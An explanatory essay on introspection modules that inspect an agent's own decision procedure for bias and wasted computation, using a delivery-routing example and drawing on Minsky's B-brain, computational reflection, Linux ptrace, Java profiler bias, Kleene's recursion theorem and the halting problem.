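# Introspection modules: how an agent can examine its own decision procedure for systematic errors

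## What is an introspection module, and what does it look at?

An introspection module is a part of an agent that looks for faults in how the agent makes decisions. It examines the rest of the agent, which handles the agent's ordinary work, such as driving, treating patients or playing chess. The module looks for bias, which repeatedly pushes decisions in the same wrong direction, and for computation that is wasted because it never changes what the agent does.

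The idea of an introspection module draws on several sources: a sketch of a two-part brain by Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research; programming languages whose programs can read and rewrite themselves; the logic of self-reference; and research into when a reasoner should stop thinking and act. By the mid-1980s, "introspection" was a general term in the field. In *A Computational Theory of Belief Introspection*, Konolige (1985) used it for an agent's ability to reflect on the workings of its own cognitive functions, then took up one case, a robot that knows what it believes. An introspection module instead examines the step from belief to action.

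### A delivery agent with two faults

An agent is any system that takes in information and uses it to choose actions, whether a person, a robot or a program. Its decision procedure is the algorithm that turns what it knows into an action. *EXAMINING THE SOCIETY OF MIND* (Singh, 2003) explains that Minsky used "agent" differently, to mean a mental component simple enough to understand.

An agent might plan routes for a delivery van in a city with a river through the middle. For each parcel, it lists 40 candidate routes, predicts how long each will take by dividing distance by speed limit, and sends the van on the one with the shortest predicted time. This routine is the agent's decision procedure, and it has two flaws.

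One is a bias. The formula has no term for the queue at the bridge, so the agent underestimates bridge routes by about six minutes. Suppose it predicts 20 minutes over the bridge and 23 through the tunnel. It picks the bridge, the trip takes 26, and the parcel arrives three minutes later than it would have through the tunnel. On a day when the tunnel would take 30 minutes, the same error does no harm, since the bridge is still the better choice. The error is systematic because it recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, so it doesn't average out. Over a hundred trips, by contrast, chance delays, such as a lorry shedding its load in front of the van, are mostly offset by unusually clear runs.

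The other fault is an inefficiency. The agent spends four-fifths of its search on routes it always rejects, because 32 of the 40 candidates go through the old town, where the lanes are too slow. Someone who looked only at the deliveries would not notice this.

The agent's computation runs in a thread, which is a single sequence of steps, and a computer can run several threads at once. The inspected thread is the one that runs the decision procedure. A finished decision may leave a trace, which is a record of the steps taken. For one parcel, the trace would contain the 40 candidates, the 40 predictions and the final choice. A snapshot is a frozen copy of the procedure's code or state at one moment. The module's verdict is what it reports about the decision procedure. It may be a prediction (the agent will take the bridge again), a diagnosis (the formula ignores queues) or a proposed change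 (add six minutes).

### Minsky's A-brain and B-brain

Minsky gave the plainest sketch of such a module. In an essay on humour, *JOKES and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious* (1980), he used an early version to explain how a mind might suppress bad lines of thought. He later devoted a page to it, *B-BRAINS*, in his book *The Society of Mind*.

A brain could be divided into two parts, an A-brain and a B-brain. The A-brain's inputs and outputs connect to the outside world, so it senses and acts there. The B-brain connects only to the A-brain, taking its inputs from the interior of A and sending its outputs back into A. B can then do to A roughly what A does to the world. It can run experiments on A, try to predict it, and change it directly or change how it learns.

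Minsky listed five things that B might learn to recognise in A, and a response to each. The right-hand column adds a counterpart to each from the delivery agent.

| Condition in A | B's response | In the delivery agent |
|---|---|---|
| A appears to be repeating itself | Make A stop and do something else | It scores the same old-town lanes for parcel after parcel |
| A seems disordered and confused | Inhibit that activity | It flips between two routes with near-equal predictions and the van never leaves |
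| A does something B considers good | Make A remember it | It finds the winning route among the first five candidates |
| A is caught up in too much detail | Make A take a higher-level view | It compares lanes at a junction before it has settled on bridge or tunnel |
| A is not specific enough | Focus A on lower-level details | It plans from district to district and overlooks one-way streets |

None of the five responses requires B to know what A is working on. Minsky compares B to a counsellor or management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without learning the details of the client's profession. This is possible because some failures can be recognised whatever the subject. Singh points out that looping and meandering can occur in any problem-solving method that involves search. In the 1980 essay, Minsky went further and held that B probably cannot know what events in A mean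 in relation to the world.

A B-brain can easily catch the delivery agent's wasted search. A counter that logs which groups of candidates ever produce a winner will flag the old-town routes after a few hundred parcels, and it needs no notion of what a lane is. The bridge bias is harder to catch. A B-brain with no grasp of content would detect no problem in any bridge decision, because the agent lists, predicts, picks and finishes without loops or dithering. B needs at least a rule that the predicted duration and the clock reading on arrival should match. Both numbers are inside A, so B still needs no view of the road, but it does need a small theory of what A's numbers are for. Smith (1984) made the general point in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* that a program that reasons about itself needs a theory that makes sense of its parts, as well as a way to refer to them. Minsky's claim that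 B can help without understanding A's task therefore holds well for wasted effort but only partly for bias.

Because B doesn't know what A's task is, it can also interfere when it shouldn't. When A is adding up a long column of numbers, for example, B sees what looks like a repetitive loop and starts to disrupt the work. Minsky suggested that this is why a person used to more variety finds such a task hard to concentrate on and complains of boredom.

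A B-brain that compares only A's operations sees "add, add, add" and steps in. It can avoid this false alarm by comparing A's whole state, because the position in the column changes with each addition, which wouldn't happen in a true loop. Maes, in *Computational reflection*, a survey of programs that reason about themselves, gives a working example in a dialect of the programming language Lisp. A function climbs from a node in a network to its parent, then to the parent's parent, looking for an attribute. If a programmer has accidentally made a node its own ancestor, the climb never ends, and the memory set aside for it overflows. The overflow triggers a handler, which retraces the climb and lists the nodes it has met. If a node comes up twice, the handler halts the search and prints a warning. If none does, the network is just very large, and the handler allots more memory and lets the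 search continue. The handler can avoid interrupting a long but valid search only because its programmer told it what a node and a parent are. Reducing false alarms this way requires B to know more about A's task, which makes B less general.

Minsky also warned that the whole system might become unstable if the A-brain and B-brain watched each other too closely, and said that one could add a C-brain to watch the B-brain.

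### Source code, traces and live state

The glossary of *The Society of Mind* defines introspection in people as the myth that minds can directly perceive their own operations. A module in a machine has no such direct perception either. It has to read the procedure's source code, a trace or the live state, and what it can find depends heavily on which of these it reads.

Source code specifies what an agent would do in every case, including those that have never come up, but not how often each case arises or how the agent's decisions turn out. From the delivery agent's code, the module could work out what the agent would do if a flood closed the tunnel. It would also find the line that divides distance by speed limit, but it couldn't tell from the code that the line is a mistake, because the arithmetic is sound and the predictions would be right in a city without traffic queues. It couldn't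 detect the wasted search from the code either, because the number of candidates that fall in the old town depends on the map and the addresses.

Traces supply those facts. In *Reflective Thinking*, from his later book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky argued that all reflection on one's thoughts has to work from records of them, which are partial descriptions of earlier mental conditions. His example is Joan, who has hurried across a road in front of a car. Afterwards she recalls deciding that being late seemed worse than a small risk of being hit. She then sees that she should have weighed the risk differently, because her injured knee had made her slower. He thought reflection should detect wrong predictions, plans that ran into obstacles and failures to get at knowledge the thinker needed. Fifty traces of bridge trips with the arrival times would reveal the delivery agent's bias at once,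 and the same traces would show that 32 old-town candidates were discarded every time.

Morgan (2013), in *A Substrate for Accountable Layered Systems*, built a system around this kind of record. One layer makes plans in a simulated world of toy blocks, and a reflective layer above it reasons about that planning. The underlying software automatically keeps an audit trail of every process, so behaviour can be traced back through the procedures and data that produced it. When a plan fails, the trail can be used to identify the thinking process responsible.

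However, a trace contains only what somebody arranged to record, and it includes outcomes only for the actions the agent took. If the delivery van has always taken the bridge, the agent's traces contain a tunnel prediction for every trip but no tunnel arrival times. A module that reads only traces could establish that the bridge predictions fall short, but it would have no evidence on whether the tunnel predictions are any better.

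Live state is the content of the agent's memory while a decision is still under way: the candidates scored so far, the current favourite, the next step. It is the only one of these sources that lets the module step in before the decision is over, for instance to cut off the search when it turns into the old town. But an unfinished decision has no outcome, so live state alone can't reveal that a prediction is wrong. It also changes as the module reads it, a problem programmers deal with by freezing the program. *THOUGHT-EXPERIMENTS*, the page before Minsky's B-brain, explains that special machinery stops a faulty program, and a private store of memory keeps enough information to restart it later as though nothing had happened. A debugging program can then study the frozen state at leisure. Minsky thought this easy for a machine that does one thing at a time and much harder for one that, like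 a brain, runs many processes at once. Freezing only one process lets the others change the situation under study, while freezing them all makes it impossible to experiment on how they interact.

Another approach keeps the program running and runs a second copy beside it. In *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, Valitutti and Trautteur (2017) modified a Lisp interpreter, a program that executes other programs step by step. At each step, their interpreter executes the instruction as usual, extracts its code, and executes it again in a parallel version with extra instructions that inspect the original. The observing copy can test a change without altering the observed one. They built only a proof of concept, and they noted that if the program is complex, there is a limit to how much inspection fits into each step.

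A good diagnosis of the delivery agent needs more than one source. Traces show that bridge trips run later than predicted, and the line responsible can be found in the code.

### Procedural and declarative introspection

Valitutti and Trautteur distinguish two ways a module can work with all this material. Following an earlier historian of the field, they trace the division to the 1950s. Minsky held that a machine needs an executable model of itself to answer questions about itself. John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, held that a machine must represent its knowledge declaratively, in something like sentences.

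In procedural introspection, a program treats its own code as data and can run, copy or rewrite it. Valitutti and Trautteur quote John Batali, who says computational introspection would require a process to be able "to access and manipulate its own program and its current context". In the delivery agent, a procedural module would call the prediction function on a bridge route, examine the result and edit the function. Valitutti and Trautteur prefer this form because it doesn't depend on how a human designer chose to describe the system.

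In declarative introspection, the module produces logical statements about the agent and draws inferences from them. This draws on an idea from Batali (1983), who argued in *Computational Introspection* that an intelligent agent should both embody a theory of how to act and represent that theory to itself. The delivery agent embodies the theory that queues don't matter, since it acts exactly as if they didn't, but it doesn't represent that theory as a statement. If it did, a module could test the statement against the traces and find it false. In *A Computational Theory of Rational Action*, Batali (1985) proposed an agent that would consult an explicit theory of rationality whenever it chose an action, including the actions involved in working out how to apply the theory.

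Researchers have built small declarative modules. *Introspective Reasoning in a Case-Based Planner* describes one attached to a planner that makes new plans by adapting old ones. The module holds assertions about how the planner ought to behave, such as that the old plan it retrieves is the best one in memory. It compares these with what the planner does, and when an assertion fails, it checks related ones to find the source of the failure. In *Using Introspective Reasoning to Refine Indexing*, Fox and Leake applied this kind of introspection to a fault much like the wasted search in the old town. They wanted the planner to consider fewer candidates and to pick ones it was more likely to adapt successfully.

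Maes makes the same distinction between procedural and declarative, and adds causal connection, the condition that makes either useful. A system is causally connected to a domain if a change in the domain produces a corresponding change in the system's internal description of it, and vice versa. Her example is a program that steers a robot arm. If somebody pushes the arm, the stored position changes to match, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves there. When a system reasons about itself, the domain is the system itself.

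Problems arise when either half of the link is missing. Suppose the delivery agent's self-description is a manual that explains its formula. If an engineer changes the formula but not the manual, the module will diagnose a procedure that the agent no longer runs. If the module edits the manual, the van will still drive the same routes. A snapshot has the same weakness by design. It stays fixed so that the module can analyze it, and applying the module's diagnosis to the running agent takes a separate step.

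In procedural introspection, causal connection is almost automatic. In the languages Maes surveys, the description that a program reads is the interpreter that runs it, so the two are always consistent. But the same text must be clear enough to reason about and efficient enough to run, and these requirements conflict. Declarative descriptions avoid that conflict, since they can be as simple as a statement that the reasoning must finish within a certain time. But then something has to make the system's behaviour comply with the statement, and Maes left open how far engineers could achieve that.

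Causal connection guarantees accuracy only for the aspects of the system that the description covers. Maes notes that no representation contains complete information about the thing it represents, and that some kernel of the system must remain unmodifiable if the system is to keep running. The terms of a description also affect which aspects it makes explicit. She compares several descriptions of the same Lisp interpreter. One, written in terms of machine registers and memory addresses, suits an analysis of time and memory use but leaves the interpreter's recursive behaviour implicit; others expose different parts. If the delivery agent's module had a description with entries for routes, predictions and picks but none for computing time, it could correct the bridge formula but could not see how much computing time the old-town search used.

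### Why ordinary learning is not enough

An agent can improve without an introspection module. Ordinary learning adjusts an agent based on its outcomes, without examining how it reached its decisions. For example, the delivery agent could compare predicted with actual duration after every trip and adjust its speed figures to close the gap. If it keeps a separate speed figure for the bridge, the bias fades after enough trips.

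Now suppose the agent has a single correction factor for the whole city. Every trip goes over the bridge and takes 26 minutes instead of the predicted 20, so the factor rises to 1.3. This corrects the bridge prediction to 26 minutes, but it also raises the tunnel prediction from 23 to 29.9, although the tunnel still takes 23. The agent keeps choosing the bridge, and each parcel arrives three minutes later than it would through the tunnel. The learning rule has nothing left to correct because the agent's predictions match its outcomes. A module that read the traces and the code together could find that all the corrections came from bridge trips and that the agent applied them to the tunnel as well, which is information the learning rule doesn't have.

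The learning rule is even less able to correct the old-town search, because a route the van never takes produces no outcome to learn from. Maes argues more broadly that a system that acquires its knowledge automatically still has finite memory, limited time and imperfect knowledge, and that it has to reason about these limits explicitly.

An introspection module differs from ordinary reasoning about the world in what it examines, but it need not use different algorithms. Cox (1994), in *Case-Based Introspection*, describes a model of introspection whose reasoning algorithm resembles the one that reasons about events in the world, but works on representations of the system's own processes. A module may also learn, as the reflective layer in Morgan's block-building system does about thinking activities, such as which ways of planning tend to fail.

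## Why can the module not simply run inside the thread it inspects?

An introspection module can use the same algorithms as the rest of the agent, so the simplest way to build one would be as another subroutine of the decision procedure. The delivery agent would list its 40 routes, predict how long each would take, call the module to check the work so far, and then pick one. This design never finishes with one kind of check, and although it works with several others, it has practical weaknesses that give engineers good reason to put the module somewhere else.

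### A replay that contains itself

Suppose the agent takes T steps to choose a route when it has no module. An engineer then inserts a call to a module that replays the decision, going through every step again and checking each one. Let C be the number of steps the module takes. The whole decision now lasts T + C steps, T for the routing and C for the module. The module has to replay all of them, and replaying a step takes at least one step, so

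C ≥ T + C.

Subtracting C from both sides leaves 0 ≥ T, which is false for any decision that takes time, so no finite C satisfies the inequality.

Suppose T is 1,000 and the call comes after step 990. The module replays 990 steps and reaches the call. To replay it, the module has to start a second copy of itself, which replays 990 steps and starts a third. No copy ever reaches step 991, so the van stays in the depot. Each copy also needs some memory to keep its place, so a real computer would eventually run out of memory, as it did in Maes's example of the network node that was its own ancestor.

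The same loop can arise between two separate programs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes two agents that each run a model of the other to find out what it will do, so neither run ends. The loop depends on which computation has to run which, so moving the module to its own thread wouldn't by itself break it.

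Replaying a finished decision takes few steps by comparison. The trace has T entries, and none of them comes from the module, because the module started after the last one was recorded. If checking an entry takes k steps, the module needs kT steps in all, or 5,000 for a 1,000-step decision at five steps per entry. The agent could do this in the same thread by picking a route, sending the van off, and calling the module before turning to the next parcel. The verdict would come too late for the parcel already sent, but this matters less for a systematic error, since the six-minute bias at the bridge will affect tomorrow's routes too.

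### Moving states and hung threads

Even a check that would terminate in theory can go wrong inside the thread, because running the module changes the state it is reading. If the module has to record which instruction the agent is executing, the current instruction is one of the module's own. Its variables take up the working memory it is supposed to measure, and its running time counts towards the decision's deadline.

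Running the module in another thread avoids that, but then the agent keeps working while the module reads. For example, the module might read that the bridge is the current favourite, and a moment later that the agent has scored 13 candidates. If the thirteenth was faster and replaced the bridge between the two readings, the module will wrongly record that the bridge was still the favourite after 13 candidates.

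Minsky argued that in any mind made of many parts, no part can know for certain what another is doing at that same moment, because every message takes time. In *Momentary Mental Time*, a page of *The Society of Mind*, he imagines meeting a friend. One part of the mind recognises the friend's face, another recognises his voice, and both send messages to other parts. The message about the face arrives first at a part concerned with places, while the message about the voice arrives first at a part that stores remembered phrases. These two parts would therefore give different reports of which came first, each correct about the order in which it received the messages. One part can only query another, and the answer is useful only if it is truthful and arrives before the other part's state has changed.

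Records such as traces and snapshots avoid the problem by showing the thread's past state rather than its current one. But to take a consistent snapshot, something has to stop the thread or catch it when no change is half-finished. The thread can do this for itself only where a programmer has written an instruction to do so.

A thread that hangs may never reach the call to the module. If the delivery agent flips endlessly between two routes with near-equal predictions, and the call comes after that loop, the module never runs. A programmer could put the call inside the loop, where the module could count the flips, but would have to guess which loop will get stuck. An inspector outside the thread needs only a clock, and it interrupts the agent if two seconds pass without a choice of route.

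### Why Linux stops a program from tracing its own threads

Debuggers have to deal with all of these problems. On Linux, they use a facility called ptrace. According to its manual page, *ptrace(2)* in the Linux man-pages, it lets one process (the tracer) observe and control another, and read or change its memory. The tracer attaches to a single thread, which must be stopped for nearly every later request. A thread that tried to trace itself would have to stop before it could read anything, and a stopped thread can't issue the request to read.

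The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, doesn't let a thread attach to itself as a tracer. It originally blocked only this case, but *Fix ptrace self-attach rule* (Torvalds, 2005) changed the check to compare thread groups. A thread group is all the threads of one process, so a tracer can't attach to its sibling threads either.

Tracing a sibling thread is logically possible. Andreas Hobein, a user whose software the change had broken, undid it and successfully traced parent, child and sibling threads. Torvalds (2006) agreed in his reply, *Trouble with ptrace self-attach rule since kernel > 2.6.14*, that well-behaved programs had never run into trouble. But the old arrangement had exposed bugs that a hostile program could exploit to crash the kernel or create an unkillable process (he had forgotten which). The problems tended to appear when a program's main thread exited while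 another of its threads was being traced, and the tracer could end up as the child of the thread it was tracing. Only two people had noticed the new rule in almost a year. As a workaround, Torvalds suggested starting a new thread that belongs to a different group but shares the program's memory.

The rule applies to control, and reading is treated differently. In *ptrace.2*, Colomar (2020), a maintainer of the Linux manual, took up a complaint that the manual was wrong to promise a thread access to others in its own group. Jann Horn replied that the manual was right about the kernel's general access check, which also governs many ways of reading a process's details. That check always lets a thread access its own group, and a comment in the code gives the reason: "Don't let security modules deny introspection". Attaching still fails because the kernel can't set up the necessary parent-child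 relationship within a group or halt the target. This describes the source code in version 5.9.14.

An introspection module built as a sibling thread could read a lot about the decision procedure but could not use ptrace to stop it. Torvalds's workaround lets it do both, which makes it close to Minsky's B-brain.

### How four Java profilers misled programmers

A profiler measures where a program spends its time, so that programmers know which parts to speed up. It does the half of an introspection module's job that would catch the delivery agent's wasted search in the old town. *Evaluating the accuracy of Java profilers* (Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues, 2010) compared xprof, hprof, jprofile and yourkit, four widely used profilers for the programming language Java. They often disagreed about which methods, as Java calls its subroutines, took the most time. When two profilers disagree, at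 least one must be wrong, so the comparison exposed errors without anyone having to know the right answer.

Mytkowicz and colleagues warn that, because of these errors, a profiler may well lead a programmer to waste time on a "cold" method, where even a large improvement hardly changes the total running time. Dragos reproduces this part of the study's abstract in *Evaluating Java profilers*.

The main cause was where the profilers took their samples. Java programs run inside a virtual machine, which must occasionally clear out memory the program no longer needs. It can do this safely only at certain places in the code, called yield points or safe points. *CMPSCI 691ST*, a set of university lecture notes by Vilk, summarises a talk by Peter Sweeney, one of the study's four authors, who reported that every profiler they tested sampled only at yield points and that this heavily biased the output.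 Manson (2010) describes the extreme case, in which the compiler puts no safe point in a busy loop so that nothing interrupts it, and most standard profilers never record the loop.

Suppose the delivery agent spends 80 of every 100 milliseconds in a tight loop that scores routes and the other 20 in a routine that sorts them, and only the sorting routine contains a yield point. A profiler requests a sample every 10 milliseconds. Requests that arrive during the loop have to wait until the sort begins, so every sample is taken during the sort. The profile shows sorting at 100 per cent of the running time when its real share is 20 per cent. This measurement error is systematic, so taking more samples doesn't reduce it.

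The profilers also changed the programs they were measuring. The compiler's decisions depend on everything else in the system, including the profiler, so each profiler can cause the safe points to fall in different places, as Manson explains. This accounts for much of the disagreement. *Improving accuracy of Java profilers* (Pendleton, 2010) quotes the study's list of contributions, which includes this observer effect and a prototype profiler that removes the bias and produces profiles a programmer can act on.

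Better placement of samples may still not be enough. By 2023, programmers had adopted newer profilers that try to avoid the bias of safe points. In *Don't Trust Your Profiler*, Burchell (2023) set out to measure how accurate profilers had become, and notes that a profiler may also assign running time to the wrong part of a program because it can't tell which source code heavily optimised machine code came from. Marr (2023), who worked on the same project, reports in *Don't Blindly Trust Your Profiler* that results varied widely between runs and didn't necessarily converge over many runs. The early results looked worse than those of 2010.

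A module inside the inspected thread has the same limitation as the four profilers. It runs only where the decision procedure calls it, and programmers tend to put those calls between stages, where the data are tidy and interruption is convenient. A module that can interrupt the thread at any moment is more likely to catch it in the middle of the old-town loop.

### Can an agent fit inside its own head?

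The inequality C ≥ T + C is about time. Demski and Garrabrant give a second argument, about space, that "an agent can't fit inside its own head." In their example, Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect. To model that world in every detail, she would have to model herself in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as she is.

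Counting states gives the same result for a computer. Suppose the delivery agent has 1,000 bits of memory, 200 of which belong to the module. The whole agent can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, but the module can be in only 2²⁰⁰. Many different agent states must therefore share the same module contents, so the module can't hold an exact copy of whatever state the agent is in.

In the comments on the online version of *Embedded Agency*, one reader objected that many fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, so a part can represent the whole perfectly. Another replied that this works only for infinite sets. A miniature fractal has as many points as the full one, but part of a finite memory has fewer states than the whole, so the reply seems right for real computers.

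But the argument rules out only exact copies of arbitrary states, which a module rarely needs. To find the bridge bias, it needs the predicted times, the arrival times and one formula. Demski and Garrabrant themselves say that an agent smaller than its world has to rely on high-level models, which describe things such as tables and chairs and leave out finer detail. A high-level model of the agent can be much smaller than the agent.

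An agent's source code, unlike an arbitrary state, is a fixed text that often has a lot of regularity, so a short description may be enough to reproduce all of it.

### Programs that obtain their own source code

At first sight, a program that contains its own text seems to face a regress, because that text would have to contain the text again, and so on without end. Programmers get round this with a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, explain the method and give an example in the programming language Python. This version is slightly shorter:

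`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The first part stores a template in `c`, with a gap marked `%r`. The second part prints the template, filling the gap with the template itself in quotation marks and turning the doubled percent sign into a single one. The output is the line above, character for character. The stored template is 21 characters long and the program is 41, so a part about half the program's size is enough to generate the whole.

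The regress stops because the program uses the template twice, once as a pattern to follow and once as plain text to copy. Zhang and colleagues point out that John von Neumann used the same device in the 1940s, when he worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. His machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes; a copier, which duplicates the tape without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs one and then the other. The tape describes these three components but doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier supplies the new machine's tape.

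The general result is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Give every program a number, and let f be any procedure that takes a program's number and always finishes by returning the number of some program. Then there is a program e for which

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e),

where φₑ is the function that program e computes and ≃ means that the two programs give the same output for every input. In other words, whatever f does to programs, at least one program behaves exactly like its own transformed version.

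The theorem gives programs access to their own code. Let f turn any program x into a new program that stores the text of x and counts the lines in which x divides a distance by a speed limit. By the theorem, some program e behaves just as f(e) does, so e counts those lines in its own text. A delivery agent could find the line responsible for its bias this way, without outside help or a regress. In practice, it would more likely open the file that stores its code, but the theorem shows that a program can inspect itself without contradiction.

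A program can also run its own code for a limited number of steps. Zhang and colleagues construct such a program by applying Kleene's theorem to a function that simulates any program for a limited number of steps. Nigel Cutland described a program of this kind in 1980 and called it "introspection". Zhang and colleagues need the limit because the theorem requires a function that always finishes. One can also write the program without the limit, but then each simulated copy starts a simulation of its own and the run never ends.

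With the limit, the run ends, but the program learns only about the beginning of its own run. Suppose it takes ten steps to simulate one, and the limit is 10,000 simulated steps. The program then works for about 100,000 steps to find out what it did in the first 10,000. It can't learn its conclusion this way, because the conclusion comes after the part it has simulated. Kleene's theorem therefore shows that a program can refer to itself without contradiction, but the inequality C ≥ T + C still applies.

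Building on the theorem, Zhang and colleagues conjecture that only a system above an "introspection threshold" can keep improving itself without human help. Such a system must be able to recover a sufficiently complete description of the unit it is improving, simulate that unit, evaluate the result and make changes. They prove that, in an idealised model, a self-contained program needs such a description to be able to direct changes to every part of itself. They acknowledge that they don't prove that programs with one will get better, and add that the outcome depends on how the system judges its own changes.

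Their paper is mostly about large language models, the programs that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT. They judge that current models haven't been shown to cross the threshold. They base this on how the models are built, since the theorem alone doesn't imply it. One reason is a practical version of the size argument. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, take up orders of magnitude more space than the text it can work on at one time, so a program that can generate its own description may still have no room to study it. The threshold also looks too demanding for ordinary fault-finding, since the delivery agent could correct its bridge formula using a description of that formula alone.

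### In-line checks that finish

The inequality assumes that the module replays every step, counts its own run among those steps, and replays them all at full length. A module that drops one of these requirements can run inside the decision procedure and finish. The table shows how much computation several such checks need for a decision of 1,000 steps.

| Check | What the module does | Cost in steps | What it gives up |
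|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Reads 400 lines of code, including its own, at five steps a line, and runs none of them | 2,000 | Facts about how often each case arises |
| Depth limit | Replays the decision, its own call included, but only three levels deep | 3,000 | The innermost copy of the agent has no module |
| Sampling | Checks every second step, including every second step of its own work | About 1,000 | Faults in the steps it skips |

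Static analysis avoids the loop because it reads a call to the module as text instead of running it. But as Demski and Garrabrant note, no program can answer some questions about what programs do in general, such as the classic question of whether a given program ever halts.

Sampling keeps the total number of checking steps finite because each round of checks takes a fixed fraction of the steps in the round before. Checking half of 1,000 steps takes 500 steps, checking half of those takes 250, then 125, and the total approaches 1,000. More generally, if checking takes a fraction r of the steps it covers, with r below 1, then a thread of T steps needs C = r(T + C) checking steps, which gives C = rT/(1 − r). At r = 1, where the module checks every step and each check takes one step, the formula divides by zero and the checking never ends, as in the original loop.

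With a depth limit, the module usually needs many more steps than the table suggests, because replaying a step seldom takes only one step. If it takes ten, one level takes 10,000 steps, two take 110,000 and three take 1,110,000. The result also describes a slightly different agent, because at the bottom level the agent decides without a module. If the module's verdicts affect what the agent does, the replay may end in a different choice from the real one.

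Time-slicing keeps everything in a single sequence of steps but divides it into turns. The machine runs the decision procedure for a while, freezes it, runs the module on the frozen state, and then resumes the procedure. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is worthwhile, shares its time in this way, as does a computer with one processor when it runs several threads. The hardware runs only one sequence, but the module is separate because it has its own saved state and something else controls when it runs.

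*Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) puts a bounded check, called a Self-Reflection Module, inside an agent's control loop and measures the effect. The agent is based on SwiftSage, in which a fast language model proposes actions and a slower one makes plans. It carries out elementary science tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-only simulated environment.

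Its main part is a gate that compares each action with the list of currently valid actions just before the action reaches the environment. The gate repairs small mismatches by fixed rules and drops any other action that isn't on the list. After each step, a stagnation detector checks the recent record for repeated observations, repeated actions that have no effect, and frequent movement that reaches no new state. If these signals cross a threshold, the module may call a Critic, a language model that suggests up to five corrective actions. It can call the Critic at most three times per episode, and the Critic's suggestions must also pass the gate. None of the three parts replays its own run, so the loop can't start.

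The tests covered 30 tasks with up to ten variations of each. The module raised the mean score from 51.67 to 64.33 and the success rate from 24 to 41 per cent, and successful runs took about 20 steps instead of 24. Judging by the logs, the gate was probably the most active part. In an average episode it dropped 20 actions, while the detector filed about ten reports and the Critic stepped in 1.35 times. When Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira let the Critic act up to six times, the score fell to 52.95, hardly better than with no module. They warn that using the Critic too often can interrupt a course of action that is going well.

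This is good evidence that an in-line check can be worth the computation it uses, at least in one simulated environment with small language models and thresholds set by hand. The gains were uneven. The success rate didn't change on medium-length tasks, and the score on one long task fell from 26.1 to 10.8. The module also does less than its name suggests. It stops an invalid action 20 times in an episode but doesn't investigate why the fast model keeps proposing invalid actions, or change that model. An introspection module that could correct the bridge formula would treat those 20 invalid actions as the symptom of a systematic error and look for the cause.

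### What remains impossible

In the strict sense, a module cannot finish replaying, step by step, a decision that includes the whole of the module's own run. This limit does not depend on which thread the module runs in. A subroutine avoids it by reading source code, sampling, stopping at a fixed depth or waiting for the decision to end, but a module in its own thread still faces it if it tries to replay a decision that is waiting for the module's verdict.

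There are strong practical reasons to run the module in a separate thread. From there it can stop the agent and read a consistent state, take samples where no programmer thought to put a call, and keep working when the agent hangs. For the delivery agent, it would be sensible to run quick checks in the agent's own thread, such as comparing the predicted time with the clock on arrival, and slow replays on snapshots in a separate one. But a separate thread can't keep the agent from reacting to the module's verdict, and if the verdict changes the decision it describes, it may no longer be true.

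## Does running the module separately remove the self-reference?

Running the module in its own thread removes the self-reference only if the agent acts without using the verdict. The module can take a snapshot of the delivery agent, work out which route the agent is about to choose, and write this verdict in a log that the agent never opens. Nothing in that computation depends on its own result. But if the agent uses the verdict to pick a route, the verdict and the route depend on each other, and the self-reference remains, now running through two threads.

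A useful module will often create this loop by design. Suppose it has detected the bridge bias and warns the agent whenever it predicts a bridge trip. The agent adds the missing six minutes to its estimate for the bridge route and picks the tunnel instead. The warning gets the parcel there sooner but also makes the module's prediction false.

### An agent that does the opposite

In the extreme case, the agent has two routes and one extra rule, which is to read the module's prediction and take the other route. The module then has no true prediction to give:

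1. It has to report either "bridge" or "tunnel".
2. If it reports "bridge", the agent takes the tunnel and the report is false.
3. If it reports "tunnel", the agent takes the bridge and the report is false.
4. There is nothing else to report, so every possible report is false.

More computing power doesn't help, since the argument applies however fast the module is and however much information it has. The module may even predict exactly what will happen. After reporting "bridge", it can correctly write "tunnel" in its private log, but it can't put the right answer in the message that the agent reads.

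Logicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a table with a row for every program, a column for every program's text used as input, and a yes or no in each cell. Reversing each entry on the diagonal gives a list of answers that differs from every row in at least one place, so no program in the table gives those answers. The contrary agent works the same way, by reversing the one entry that concerns itself.

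### What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Alan Turing used a diagonal argument in the 1930s to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will halt on any given input. Suppose a program H could do this and always finished. A programmer could then write a program D that takes a program's text and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong, so H can't exist. H corresponds to the module, and D to the contrary agent.

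Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applied this to anything that makes decisions by fixed rules. No general method can determine whether such a decision-maker will reach a decision at all, let alone which one.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from halting to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as sending a van over the bridge for at least one address. No method can always finish and correctly tell, for every program, whether the program has the property. To see why, take a program X that may or may not halt, and write a routing program that first runs X, ignores the result, and then sends the van over the bridge. This routing program uses the bridge exactly when X halts. A method that could always tell whether a program uses the bridge could therefore solve the halting problem.

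Both theorems rule out a single method that always finishes and is always right about every program. They don't prevent a module from being right about the one program it inspects. The delivery agent's code scores 40 candidates and stops, and a module can confirm that it halts by checking that the loop has a fixed length. A module can also return "don't know" in hard cases, or run a program for a limited time and report only what happened in that time. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a line that divides distance by speed limit. It also doesn't apply to how much work the program does to reach a given answer, and the old-town waste is in that work.

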